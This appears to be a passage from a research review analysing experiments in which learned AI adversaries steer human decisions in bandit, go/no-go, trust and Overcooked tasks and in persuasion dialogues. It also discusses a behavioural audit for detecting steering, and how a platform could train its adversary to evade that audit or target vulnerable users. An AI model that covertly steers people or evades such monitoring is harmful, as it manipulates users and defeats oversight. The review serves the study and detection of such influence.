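In the go/no-go task, the adversary may have caused more errors without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose a person's chance of wrongly pressing for a no-go shape rises steadily from 17% at the start of the session to 37% at the end, whatever order the shapes come in. Spreading 35 no-go shapes evenly would produce about 9.5 errors. Making them steadily more common, from none at the start to the most at the end, would produce about 10.6. The difference is half the observed increase, and it comes entirely from testing people when they were already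 more likely to fail.

The rest of the increase could be steering in the fuller sense, where the early part of the sequence makes later errors more likely. With few no-go shapes early on, people have more time to get used to pressing without checking. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing two groups different sequences for the first 250 shapes and the same sequence for the last 100. If the groups made different numbers of errors on the last 100, the earlier shapes must have changed how people responded.

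*Attractor Inversion* makes a stronger case that the bandit and go/no-go effects are alike, arguing that in both tasks the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions rather than influencing one trial at a time. For no-go shapes, the fixed point in its fitted networks moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If these are the log-odds of pressing the key, they correspond to probabilities of 6% and 79%, so a steered person who kept seeing no-go shapes would end up pressing for most of them. But people in the experiment correctly held back on at least two thirds of the no-go shapes on average. The fixed point probably describes what the network would do after a long run of no-go shapes, which people rarely or never saw, so it is weak evidence that the adversary changed people in the same way as in the bandit task.

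The bandit adversary depends on people not seeing the rewards it assigns to the option they don't choose. In the trust game, the investor sees every repayment but can't see whether the trustee plans to keep repaying, so showing people more results would give them little protection against MAX.

MAX also does worse when people lose trust in it, since a suspicious investor hands over less. By contrast, the attacks in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023) are designed to make people trust and rely on an AI adviser less.

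An investor can protect themselves from MAX by reasoning backwards. A selfish trustee will repay nothing in round ten, so it makes sense to invest nothing then. The trustee therefore has no reason to repay in round nine either, and so on back to the first round. Some people seem to reason this way. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that experienced players trust much less when they know how many rounds there will be.

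But an investor who follows this reasoning fully finishes with 200 units against any trustee. With FAIR, they could have earned up to 300 in rounds where both sides earned the same amount. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested as investors show the same trade-off. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they earned more than their MAX adversaries. They were just as cautious with FAIR, and both sides earned less as a result.

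## Why steering works less well on people than on the model

The bandit adversary produced a bias of 76.4% in the learner model but only 70% in people. Transfer is the share of the effect on the model that survives on people. Since a bias of 50% means no effect, the calculation is:

Transfer = (70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) = 20 / 26.4 ≈ 76%

About a quarter of the effect disappeared with people, and this gap of 6.4 points is unlikely to be chance. If individual biases varied as much as they did under RaCaS, with a standard deviation of about 17 points, the average for 157 people would have a standard error of only about 1.4 points. In the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues also found that their adversaries did slightly worse against people than in simulation.

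In the earlier check on simulated Q-learners, transfer was 23.4/23.8, or 98%, so fitting a network and training against it needn't make steering much less effective. But unlike people, those Q-learners all followed one simple rule that never changed, and were the same in the test as in the training data.

### Possible causes of the loss

One possible cause is covariate shift. The learner model's training data came from reward schedules that didn't depend on people's choices, and the adversary creates sessions that such schedules rarely produce. If a square's 25 rewards are placed at random among the 100 trials, someone who tries that square 15 times has about a 0.9% chance of never winning there. Even if all 484 people in the training data had tried it 15 times, only about four would have had this experience, but the adversary tries to give it to everyone. The learner model still predicts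 what such a person will do next, but it has been trained on very few similar examples.

Training the adversary makes this problem worse because the search favours tactics that the model overrates. Suppose ten unfamiliar tactics work equally well on people, but the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically 5 points. The adversary will use the tactic with the highest estimate, and that estimate will, on average, be nearly 8 points too high.

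Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that steering also worked less well because the people in the test differed from those in the training data. For example, an adversary cannot steer a person who clicks at random. If 24% of the test group clicked at random and everyone else responded exactly as the model predicted, the average bias would be 70%. The researchers offer the same explanation for the trust game, but it is less convincing there because they recruited both groups through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

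Differences between people can also reduce transfer. Suppose that, after an unrewarded try at the non-target square, half of people return to the target 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time. Until the network has seen enough of a person's choices to distinguish the two types, its best prediction is a 60% chance of returning. This is right on average, but if the adversary assigns a reward to the non-target square on the next trial, people of the second type will find it 70% of the time. The network may adjust too slowly to keep the adversary from repeating the mistake.

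Finally, people may change strategy. Unlike the old schedules, the adversary reacts to their choices, so someone who suspects this and tests it could find that they are right, and might start choosing unpredictably on purpose. The network can imitate such a change only if enough people in the training data did something similar.

Dezfouli and colleagues did not separate these causes, but some fairly simple checks would help. Researchers could give new participants the old schedules. If the model predicted their choices less accurately than those of people left out of its original training data, the two groups probably differ. Others could also use the study's anonymised data, which is publicly deposited, to see when the model's predictions failed. Failures in situations that were rare in the training data would suggest covariate shift. If the model was wrong about certain people from the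 start, individual differences would be more likely. If its predictions for someone only became wrong partway through, that person may have changed strategy. These causes overlap, since a person who changes strategy also creates an unfamiliar history.

### Swapping the adversaries

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran each bandit adversary against the network that the other one had trained on. The biases were:

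| Adversary trained for | Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

All four numbers come from simulations. No people took part in the test that produced the 58.1%, although the paper describes it as the result of applying the Q-learning adversary "to humans". Both swaps used learner models, according to a figure caption in the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues.

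On each network, the mismatched adversary had only 22% to 31% of the effect of the adversary built for that network. By comparison, the effect on real people was 76% of the effect on the learner model. So the model must have captured a lot about how people respond that Q-learning leaves out.

An adversary trained for people might fail on a Q-learner if it hides a reward on the non-target square just after an unrewarded try there. With a value of 0.25 for the target and 0 for the other square, the Q-learner from the earlier examples (α = 0.5, β = 3) chooses the non-target square 32% of the time. An unrewarded try doesn't change this because the square's value is already zero, so the learner will find the hidden reward about a third of the time. When it does, the non-target square's value rises to 0.5, and the learner becomes more likely to choose that square than the target.

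Part of the drop to 55.2% may have a more technical cause. The network fitted to people stores ten numbers and the one fitted to Q-learners stores five, so the adversary trained for people can't take the Q-learner network's hidden state as input. Presumably the network fitted to people tracked the choices instead, as it does when the adversary faces a real person. If so, it processed a Q-learner's choices as if a person had made them.

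Running the Q-learning adversary on real people would help explain the missing 6.4 points. The 76.4% is probably too high as a prediction, because the adversary that achieved it was searching for weaknesses in that particular network, including ones that people don't share. The Q-learning adversary's 58.1% doesn't have this problem. If real people also came out at about 58%, the model would be accurate in general, and most of the gap would probably come from the other adversary exploiting the model's errors. If a quarter of the test group were impossible to steer, the result would be closer to 56%. Distinguishing these two explanations would take around 600 people, because the predicted results differ by only two points.

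### Making the model more reliable

Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit covariate shift. The ten-cell GRU for the bandit task has roughly 450 weights, fitted to 48,400 choices. A network this small has less freedom to make strange predictions where it has no data, but those predictions can still be wrong. Plain Q-learning has only two parameters, yet it makes confident predictions for every possible history, and many of them are bad. Cross-validation doesn't solve this either, because it tests each network on the same kind of schedule it was trained on.

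They also mention that offline reinforcement learning has several solutions to the problem, which researchers in that field call extrapolation error. A common one is to penalise the adversary for going into unfamiliar territory:

Penalised reward = adversarial reward − λ × uncertainty

To estimate the uncertainty, researchers can train several learner models on different parts of the data and measure how much their predictions differ. λ sets how cautious the adversary is. Suppose five models predict biases of 73%, 74%, 74%, 74% and 75% for one tactic, and 62%, 70%, 80%, 86% and 92% for another. The second tactic has the higher average, 78% against 74%. But if the penalty is one standard deviation, the scores become about 73 for the first and 67 for the second, so the adversary will choose the first. Conservative Q-learning, a method that doesn't use a learner model, builds similar caution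 into the adversary's value estimates.

A penalty can fail because all five models may agree on a wrong prediction, especially if they have the same design and learned from the same schedules. If λ is too large, the adversary will stick to reward sequences that were already common in the data, which may not steer people much.

The most direct remedy, mentioned earlier, is to refit the learner model on sessions with the adversary, train a new adversary and repeat. Dezfouli and colleagues only "conjecture that the procedure will often converge".

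More rounds could help, because each one supplies data from the situations the last adversary led the model into. A tactic that relied on an error there should then stop working on the model. At 40 cents plus about 25 cents in winnings each, another 157 people would cost around $100 before the website's fees. But each new adversary could find a new error, and it might take many rounds to run out of them.

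The new data also has a weakness that the old data didn't. A trained adversary always assigns the same rewards given the same inputs, so people with the same history who make the same choice all get the same result. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data how those people would have reacted to a different result. They could fix this by having the adversary assign rewards at random on, say, one trial in ten. This would slightly weaken the steering during data collection but make the effects of rewards much easier to learn.

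Even if refitting closed the gap between the model and people, it might not make steering more powerful. The gap could close because the predicted bias fell from 76% to 70%, in which case the researchers would only have a more accurate estimate of how hard people are to steer.

### Fixed points in a four-unit network

Another approach is to look for signs of steering in people. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer, Bakshi and Kulkarni, does this with its four-number networks, the size that performed best in all 25 of its cross-validation tests. Researchers choose one event, such as picking option 0 and getting nothing, and search for a fixed point, which is a set of values for the four numbers that the event leaves unchanged. If repeating the event also moves nearby values towards the fixed point, that point is an attractor.

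The main result is that the fixed point for an unrewarded choice of option 0 shifted from −0.24 to +1.11. These numbers are probably log-odds, since the paper reports other results in logits, which are the same thing. In a permutation test, randomly relabelling the data gave a shift this large less than 0.1% of the time.

If a Q-learner keeps choosing option 0 and never wins, that option's value, Q₀, shrinks towards zero while the other value, Q₁, stays the same. The log-odds of choosing option 0 are β(Q₀ − Q₁), so they approach a fixed point of −βQ₁. With β = 3, a Q₁ of 0.08 gives −0.24. But no Q₁ gives +1.11, because Q₁ would have to be negative, and a Q-learner that starts at zero and receives rewards of 0 or 1 never has a negative value. So the steered behaviour seems to involve something that plain Q-learning lacks, perhaps a habit of repeating choices or an expectation that a win is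 due after several losses.

The formula also shows that a fixed point can move without any change in how someone learns. Suppose Q₁ is 0.25 in ordinary sessions, which puts the fixed point at −0.75. An adversary that hides the rewards on option 1 could keep Q₁ near zero, which would put the fixed point near 0. The learner would have the same α and β in both cases but different experience. One could test the size of this effect by running simulated Q-learners through ordinary and adversarial sessions, fitting four-unit networks to both, and comparing the fixed points. If they differed a lot, a shift in people's fixed points would be weaker evidence that the adversary had changed how they learn.

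### Does the whole landscape change?

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website has two abstracts for *Attractor Inversion* that describe the same results differently. One says that adversaries reshape the "entire attractor landscape", while the other says that they reshape only "specific components".

For the bandit task, the second description fits better, since only the fixed points for unrewarded choices moved significantly. The result for rewarded choices (p = 0.396) doesn't rule out an effect, though. The first description fits the go/no-go task better, since the fixed points for both kinds of shape changed. The fixed point for no-go shapes changed sign, and the attractor for go shapes broke up into several unstable fixed points, so a run of go shapes no longer pulled the network towards one stable state.

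The abstracts may differ in emphasis because they were written for different workshops. The one about components probably belongs to ICML's *2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning*, which covers how systems build complex concepts out of reusable parts. The one that stresses auditing is harder to place because it would suit several of the 44 workshops listed in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026), including the one on technical AI governance.

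It is also unclear whose behaviour the results describe, because both abstracts refer to human data without naming its source. A re-analysis of the 2020 data seems likely, since the tasks match two of those that Dezfouli and colleagues used and the abstracts contrast their small networks with a GRU. But in 2020 the bandit adversary and the ordinary sessions involved different people, so that data has no before-and-after measurement for each person. To study individual susceptibility, George and colleagues would have needed new data or a substitute. For example, they could have fitted a network to each person and run an adversary against it, but then the results on susceptibility would describe the networks rather than the people.

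### Who resists?

*Attractor Inversion* reports a correlation of −0.60 between baseline and susceptibility, with a slope of −0.86. If susceptibility means how far the fixed point moves, someone who starts one logit higher moves 0.86 logits less on average, and so ends up 0.14 higher. The published figures then imply a correlation of about 0.12 between where people start and where they end up. So the baseline helps predict how far someone will move, but is a poor predictor of how strongly they will prefer the option afterwards.

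The 36% of subjects the paper classes as resistant were close to indifferent at baseline. The slope doesn't explain their resistance. If the group's shift of 1.35 logits is an average of individual shifts, someone with a baseline of zero should still move up by about 1.1. Many of the resistant subjects may have barely been paying attention. People who click at random will look indifferent at baseline and under any schedule. The 2020 bandit analysis excluded nobody, so it could easily have included some of them.

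The average across those 157 people was 70%. If 36% of them stayed at 50%, the other 64% must have averaged about 81%, which is higher than the learner model's average. In that case, the adversary would have worked very well on most people and not at all on the rest.

### Detecting steering from behaviour logs

George and colleagues propose using fixed points to check whether a platform is steering its users. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option, and flag the user if that point drifted outside the range that is normal without steering. The auditor would not need access to the platform's algorithm or to the rewards that users missed. George and colleagues call the method deployable, but neither abstract reports a trial on new people or a false-alarm rate.

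False alarms matter a lot if steering is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 users are steered, and the audit flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It will flag 80 steered users and 495 others, so only 14% of the flags will be correct. The audit would be much better at checking a platform that steers everyone, because it would flag about 80% of users instead of the 5% expected if no one were steered.

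But the auditor has to know what is normal. In the laboratory, that baseline can come from people whose rewards were randomly timed. A commercial platform may have no such group, since it decides what every user experiences. Users' fixed points could also drift for innocent reasons, for example because one option got better and they formed a habit of choosing it.

The network learns the fixed points from behaviour, so monitoring can't work before effects on behaviour become observable, although the abstract about components says it could. The network might still pick up small changes before they are obvious in a simple count of choices. How early depends on how much data each user provides, and the 100 choices in a bandit session are not many for fitting a network to one person.

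The other abstract also suggests using the baseline to identify vulnerable people before any steering begins. A regulator could use this information to protect them, but a platform could use it to choose whom to target. A platform that knew about the audit could also train its adversary to keep users' fixed points within the normal range, although this would probably make the steering less effective.

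A fair test of the audit would run it on unlabelled sessions from new people, some with randomly timed rewards, some with the learned adversary and some with RaCaS. Including RaCaS would show whether the audit detects steering in general or only the patterns of one kind of adversary.

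## Learning to influence a human partner from recorded play

An AI system can also learn to steer people without practising on a learner model. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI player on recordings of people playing a cooking game together, then had it play with real people. In one game it influenced its partner in a way nobody in the recordings had, by putting a plate on the counter near them. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying and served the soup instead.

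The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, in which two players share a grid kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. To make each soup, they carry three tomatoes or onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook and put it on a plate. At each step, a player can stand still, move in one of four directions, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both players share the score, so the adversarial reward is the team's reward.

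Hong and colleagues used only recordings for several reasons. People make too many kinds of mistakes for anyone to write a realistic simulated partner by hand, a good simulator of the environment is often impractical, and testing tactics on live people can be unsafe. Offline reinforcement learning avoids these problems by learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded interactions.

### Conservative Q-learning

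The recordings can serve as a ready-made replay buffer, the store of past steps from which deep Q-learning trains. The target for Q(s, a) is almost the same as for the bandit adversary:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The only addition is the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Hong and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value.

The maximum causes a problem because it covers all six actions, including ones that nobody in the recordings took in that situation. The network's values for those actions are only guesses, and the maximum picks out the guesses that are too high. An adversary training against a learner model would soon try the overrated action and lower its estimate when the action failed. With only recordings, nothing corrects the error, and it spreads to the value estimates for the states that lead to that situation.

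Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the loss for each recorded step:

Loss = [Q(s, a) − target]² + λ[log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The sum runs over every action b that the player could have taken. Suppose a player has three options, and the network values moving left at 2, moving right at 2 and interacting at 5. If the recorded player moved left, the penalty is log(e² + e² + e⁵) − 2, or about 3.1. Lowering the value of interacting from 5 to 1 would reduce the penalty to about 0.9. Training therefore lowers that value unless enough recordings show people interacting in similar situations.

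If a softmax turned the Q-values into probabilities, the penalty would be the negative log-probability of the recorded action, which is the loss researchers use to fit a learner model. CQL therefore combines ordinary Q-learning with imitation of the people in the recordings, and λ sets the weight on imitation. At λ = 0 the method has no protection against wildly inaccurate Q-value estimates, and when λ is very large it does little more than copy people.

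### Stitching

A model that only copied the recorded players would be no better at influencing partners than they were, and they hardly tried to. Players in Overcooked mostly respond to what their partner is doing and take the next available job. CQL can do better by combining parts of different recordings, which researchers call stitching.

In one recording, a player picks up a plate, realises they want onions, and leaves the plate on the counter. No one uses it, and the pair scores little. In another recording, a player sees a plate right beside them, stops what they were doing, and uses the plate to serve a soup.

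Suppose a delivery is worth 1 and comes 15 steps after the second recording reaches the state with the plate beside the partner. The network learns that this state is worth about 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. In the first recording, a player brings about a similar state by putting down a plate. The target for that action is 0 + 0.99 × 0.86, or 0.85, even though that player scored nothing as a result. This is because Q-learning bases an action's value on the best known continuation, wherever it occurred in the recordings.

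This works only if the network treats the two kitchens as similar. Hong and colleagues made this easier by describing each state with 64 hand-chosen numbers, such as the positions of the nearest plate and the other player relative to the AI player. A network given camera images instead would probably need many more recordings to learn that the kitchens are similar.

Stitching can also mislead, because the recorded players decided for themselves where to leave plates and when to pick them up. If most people who picked up a nearby plate were about to serve the soup anyway, the network will overestimate how well a plate can redirect someone who is busy with onions. The CQL penalty doesn't correct this error, because it lowers the values of rare actions, and the error comes from attributing common actions to the wrong cause.

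### The first experiment

Hong and colleagues trained the AI player on 25 recordings of 1,200 steps each. In 20 of them, pairs of people played by the normal rules. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know about this reward and so had trouble predicting their partner's actions, which added some variety to the data.

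The AI player then had to pursue goals that the recorded pairs did not have. In a layout called Asymmetric Advantages, soups counted double if the human partner delivered them. In Forced Coordination, soups made only from tomatoes counted double. The researchers could recalculate the rewards in the existing recordings, so they didn't need new recordings.

They compared the AI player with three others:

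- Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy the recorded players.
- Filtered cloning copies only the 10 recordings with the highest rewards.
- Fictitious co-play uses no human data and instead trains an AI player with a population of simulated partners that have learned by playing against copies of themselves. It needs a simulator of the game.

Ten people took part, and each AI player played 30 games of 400 steps in each layout. The offline AI player had the highest average score on both the normal and the new goals, with a larger lead on the new ones. Hong and colleagues published the scores as bar charts, so the exact lead is hard to state. The results make sense because cloning cannot do much better than the people it copies, who had been playing for a different goal. Fictitious co-play prepares an AI player for partners who play sensibly, but people don't play sensibly when they don't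 know about a bonus.

The researchers checked that the plate trick appears nowhere in the recordings. But the five modified recordings made one part of it, putting things on counters, more common than usual. Training another AI player without those five would show how much the result depended on them.

The total score is also an indirect measure of influence. In Asymmetric Advantages, if the person delivers a share p of the soups, the average soup is worth 1 + p. Raising that share from 50% to 80% increases the score by 20%, but so does making 20% more soup without influencing the person. Reporting the share of soups that people delivered would have distinguished these two cases.

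### Latent strategy

A well-placed plate affects a single decision, but Hong and colleagues also wanted to change what a partner did for the rest of the game, for example by getting them to fetch tomatoes instead of onions. To do this, the AI player has to recognise what its partner is currently trying to do, partly so that it can stop interfering once the partner has changed strategy. A latent strategy is a learned numerical summary of what a partner is trying to do.

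The idea came from LILI ("learning and influencing latent intent"), an earlier method that Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*. A LILI agent plays many rounds with the same partner or opponent. An encoder network compresses the last round into eight numbers, and a decoder network uses them to predict the events and rewards of the next round. Without any labels for the other player's strategies, the encoder learns to store whatever about that player helps the decoder predict. A policy then uses the eight numbers to choose the agent's actions. It is trained to maximize its total reward over many rounds, so it can benefit from ending one round in a way that changes the other player's strategy in the next.

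Xie and colleagues tested LILI in air hockey with two robot arms. One robot took shots, always aiming away from where the other had last blocked. LILI controlled the blocking robot and blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for reinforcement learning without a latent strategy. It also earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and by choosing where to block, it got the other robot to shoot left 41% of the time. Without influence, the shots were spread evenly over left, middle and right. Because the shooting robot never aimed at the same place twice in a row, at most 50% of its shots could go left.

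However, LILI never influenced a person. The researchers had planned a study with more than ten people, but the pandemic limited their access to the laboratory. The influencing version had also learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when human shots were less precise than a robot's. Only a version that didn't try to influence its opponent played against a human expert. It blocked 29 of the one expert's 40 shots, compared with 18 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

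Hong and colleagues adapted the method to recordings of people, and let the strategy change during a game rather than only between games. Their encoder reads the last four states and produces eight numbers, z. In their general description, the decoder predicts the next state of the whole kitchen. The decoder they actually built has an easier job, which is to predict the partner's next action from z alone. Training maximises this quantity:

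log d(ã | z) − KL[f(z | h), p(z)]

Here ã is the partner's next action, h is the recent history, f is the encoder and d is the decoder. The first term is higher when the decoder gives a higher probability to the action the partner took. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's current estimate of z has moved from p(z), its estimate one step earlier.

To see how the two terms balance, suppose z is a single number with a variance of 1. Moving its average by 0.5 then adds a penalty of 0.125, and moving it by 2 adds a penalty of 2. Raising the predicted probability of the partner's action from 18% to 82% gains about 1.5, so one surprising step does not justify the larger move. But the penalty applies only once, while the better predictions continue, so a real change of plan soon justifies the move.

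The final policy is CQL with z as an extra input, so the network learns Q(s, a, z) instead of Q(s, a). This version still uses a learner model in some sense, because the encoder and decoder together predict a person's next action, and the AI player uses the encoder's output much as the bandit adversary used the learner model's hidden state. But the method doesn't use the decoder to generate simulated games for the AI player to practice on.

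Four states are also a very short history. They can show that a partner is walking towards the onions, but not that the AI player blocked the way there 50 steps ago. The eight numbers may therefore describe the partner's current task better than they describe any settled plan.

### Blocking the onions

The second experiment used two more open layouts, Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, in which players can get in each other's way. Soups made only from tomatoes again counted double. For each layout, the researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps. One player knew about the bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try to influence their partner, so these recordings, unlike the first set, were likely to include examples of the influence the AI player had to learn.

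The AI player learned to block its partner when the partner seemed to be heading for the onions. Once the partner turned towards the tomatoes, the AI player went back to its own work.

Hong and colleagues compared five AI players, which differed mainly in how they used information about the partner:

| AI player | How it takes the partner into account |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies people's responses to the current state |
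| Plain offline learning | Uses the current state only |
| Memory | Adds recent states, with no separate training to predict the partner |
| Offline LILI | Uses a latent strategy that it updates only every few steps |
| Latent | Updates its latent strategy at every step |

The same ten people played with these AI players, again for 30 games in each condition. The latent version scored highest on average. The memory version had the same information and did much better than cloning and plain offline learning, but not as well as the latent version. Hong and colleagues suggest that a network learns more easily when predicting the partner and choosing how to influence them are separate tasks. The latent version also beat offline LILI by a wide margin, but this is weak evidence about LILI as Xie and colleagues designed it, since LILI normally improves by playing new rounds.

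The most useful check replaced the person with a scripted partner who always fetched onions, whatever the AI player did. All five methods then scored about the same. If the latent version had just played the cooking game better, it should have kept its lead. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on a partner who can respond.

This is good evidence, but the scripted partner may have narrowed the gap between the scores for another reason. A partner who keeps putting onions in the pot prevents the team from earning the tomato bonus for much of the game, and a better AI player could have gained most from that bonus. A more direct measure would be the share of tomatoes among the ingredients people picked up, especially after the AI player stopped blocking the onions. If people went back to onions as soon as they could reach them, the AI player would have changed their route without changing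 their strategy.

### Could people simply have been practising?

Each average comes from 30 games played by only ten people, so the 30 results are not independent. If the ten shared the games equally, each person played three per condition. If half of the variation in scores came from differences between people, those 30 games would give about as much information as one game each from 15 people.

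The same ten people took part in both experiments. If the games were split equally, each person played at least 24 in the first and 30 in the second. Some games in the first experiment had a tomato bonus, so people may have started the second already suspecting that tomatoes were valuable. That could have helped every AI player, but the paper doesn't give the order in which people played with them. If the latent version tended to come late, it would have had the most experienced partners.

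Hong and colleagues also report that the score was much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. They take this as a sign of influence, since their AI player changes its behaviour only when its partner does. But the score could rise without any influence, because a game begins with empty pots. If a pair delivers its first soup at step 60 and another every 30 steps after that, it will deliver two soups in the first 100 steps and three in the last 100, a 50% improvement with no change in how either of them plays. The fair comparison is with the improvement for people paired with a cloned AI player, who also start with empty pots.

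Practice can also change how people play, without any attempt to influence them. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), 18 pairs of people improved steadily over 20 games of Overcooked. Another 23 people played 20 games with an AI player that never changed and had not been trained to influence people. Their scores stayed flat, apparently because the AI player could do most of the work alone. But they gradually delivered a larger share of the soups themselves, which is the change that the AI player in Asymmetric Advantages was supposed to produce.

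Later Overcooked studies are better designed to deal with these problems. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people each played eight rounds in a row with one AI player before moving on to the next. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which AI player was which. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gave people a practice session, then a four-minute game of 2,400 steps with each of three AI players, also in random order. At that speed, a 400-step game would last 40 seconds, which is very little time to change someone's strategy. Samples have also grown, with 73 people in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) each playing one game with each of six AI players.

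An experiment could test for influence itself by replacing the AI player with a neutral partner partway through the game, without telling the person. If people who had been blocked from the onions still chose more tomatoes than people who hadn't, the influence would have continued after the blocking stopped.

### With or without a learner model

Nobody seems to have tried both approaches on the same task with the same people. The bandit experiment and the first kitchen experiment differ in these ways:

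| | Learner model (bandit) | Recordings only (kitchen) |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 484 people, 100 choices each | 25 recordings of pairs, 1,200 steps each |
| Simulator of the task | Needed | Not needed |
| Tests before meeting people | Thousands of simulated sessions | No simulated partner to test with |
| Changing the goal | Train a new adversary on the same model | Recalculate the rewards and retrain |
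| What researchers can inspect | Predicted choices after any reward | Estimated value of each action |

The kitchen recordings contain 30,000 steps, not many fewer than the 48,400 choices in the bandit records, but they show much less of how people differ because 25 recordings of pairs can involve at most 50 people. The recordings also need to include actions close to those the AI player will later use. If nobody had ever left a plate on a counter, CQL would have had no basis for assigning that action a high value.

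A simulator is easy to write for a task with two squares that either give a reward or don't. For a robot in a real kitchen, it would have to cover objects and movement as well as the person, so the case for recordings gets stronger as the task becomes more realistic. The drawback of relying on recordings is that researchers find out how well their AI player works only when they test it with people. Dezfouli and colleagues had a simulator, so they could discard 161 of their 162 adversaries without testing them on anyone.

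A learner model is also easier to inspect. Researchers can feed it any history and see how it predicts a person will respond, which is how Dezfouli and colleagues worked out that their adversary exploited alternation. A Q-network can assign a high value to placing a plate without showing whether this is because the partner will pick it up, so Hong and colleagues had to watch the games to find out. Their latent version is a little easier to inspect because its decoder predicts the partner's next move.

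CQL stays close to what people did in the recordings, so it is less likely than an adversary trained against a learner model to rely on tactics that fail on real people. Its influence can still be harmful. Because of stitching, an AI player could learn to influence people even if someone who read every recording would find no attempt to do so. The same recordings can also serve a new goal, good or bad, once someone recalculates the rewards. Hong and colleagues warn that influence can do harm when an AI system, such as a recommender system, has the wrong objective. It is a separate question whether undisclosed help counts as manipulation.

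Explicit models of people remain common. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses models of how people play chess to decide when and how to help them. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues give their robot a bank of policies, each describing one way a person might pursue a goal. The robot steers the person towards situations where those policies predict different actions, so that the person's next move reveals their goal.

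In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 62 students herd virtual cattle with one of three AI partners. The partner that followed a rule derived from human play came closest to the way two people coordinate, followed by one trained alongside that rule and then one trained only with copies of itself. The study measured coordination rather than influence, but it suggests that using even a rough model of human behavior is better than using none.

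### Where the method stands now

Researchers have since used offline reinforcement learning to influence people mainly in conversation, and much of the work on Overcooked now uses simulated partners. None of the later studies described here repeats the 2023 experiments with more people and a control for practice.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use simulated teams in Overcooked instead of recorded human play, mainly because recordings become harder to collect with every new task and team size. They train a pool of these teams and a network that estimates which team the current game most resembles. Their AI player earns extra reward when the game starts to look more like that of a high-scoring team. They tested it with 30 people, of whom ten played with it alone and 20 in pairs. Compared with two strong alternatives across three layouts and both team sizes, it was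 significantly better in 4 of the 12 comparisons. In one layout with a single human partner, for example, it averaged 251 points against 217 and 174.

Robotics researchers still use recorded games. In *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025) compared offline algorithms on data from real games between people and a robot, because training the robot live would take a lot of data and might make users uncomfortable.

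In conversation, an AI system's actions are the things it says. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, started with 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. Few of the persuaders were skilful, so there were few good exchanges to combine. The researchers therefore had a language model review each finished conversation and suggest better replies. A second language model, trained on the recorded conversations, wrote how each one might then have continued. The researchers used both the real and invented conversations for offline reinforcement learning.

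This method combines the two approaches, because the model that writes the continuations is a learner model for conversation. Levine argues in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that this is a natural use for language models, since they predict which keys people will press. But Hong, Lin and colleagues found that many language models without the extra training wrote partners who were too agreeable, which would have made persuasion look easier than it is.

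The donations don't support the abstract's claim that the method greatly outperformed earlier ones with real people. In tests with 15 people, the average donation was $0.57, compared with $0.52 and $0.51 for the two best alternatives. Individual donations varied so much that, even with 45 conversations per AI system, the standard error of the difference between the top two would be about 15 cents, three times the difference itself. The method's clear advantage, $0.85 against $0.64, was with simulated donors.

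*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), the most recent conversational study, trained a system to persuade residents to leave their homes during a wildfire. At each turn, the system chooses one of several persuasion styles based on those of earlier operators, and a language model writes the reply in that style. The system learns which style to choose through implicit Q-learning, a relative of conservative Q-learning (CQL) that never estimates the value of choices missing from the data, so it doesn't need to penalise them.

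With simulated residents, DiPS succeeded in 17 of 27 conversations, while the same language model with no special training succeeded in 22. With people playing the residents, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations, compared with 42 for the other model. A lead of two conversations could easily be chance, but DiPS's poor result in simulation didn't carry over to people. The researchers then gave the simulated residents more realistic objections, and DiPS had the higher success rate, 92% to 88%. On the four characters that both groups faced, human operators in earlier studies persuaded 89% of residents, compared with 72% for the AI systems taken together.

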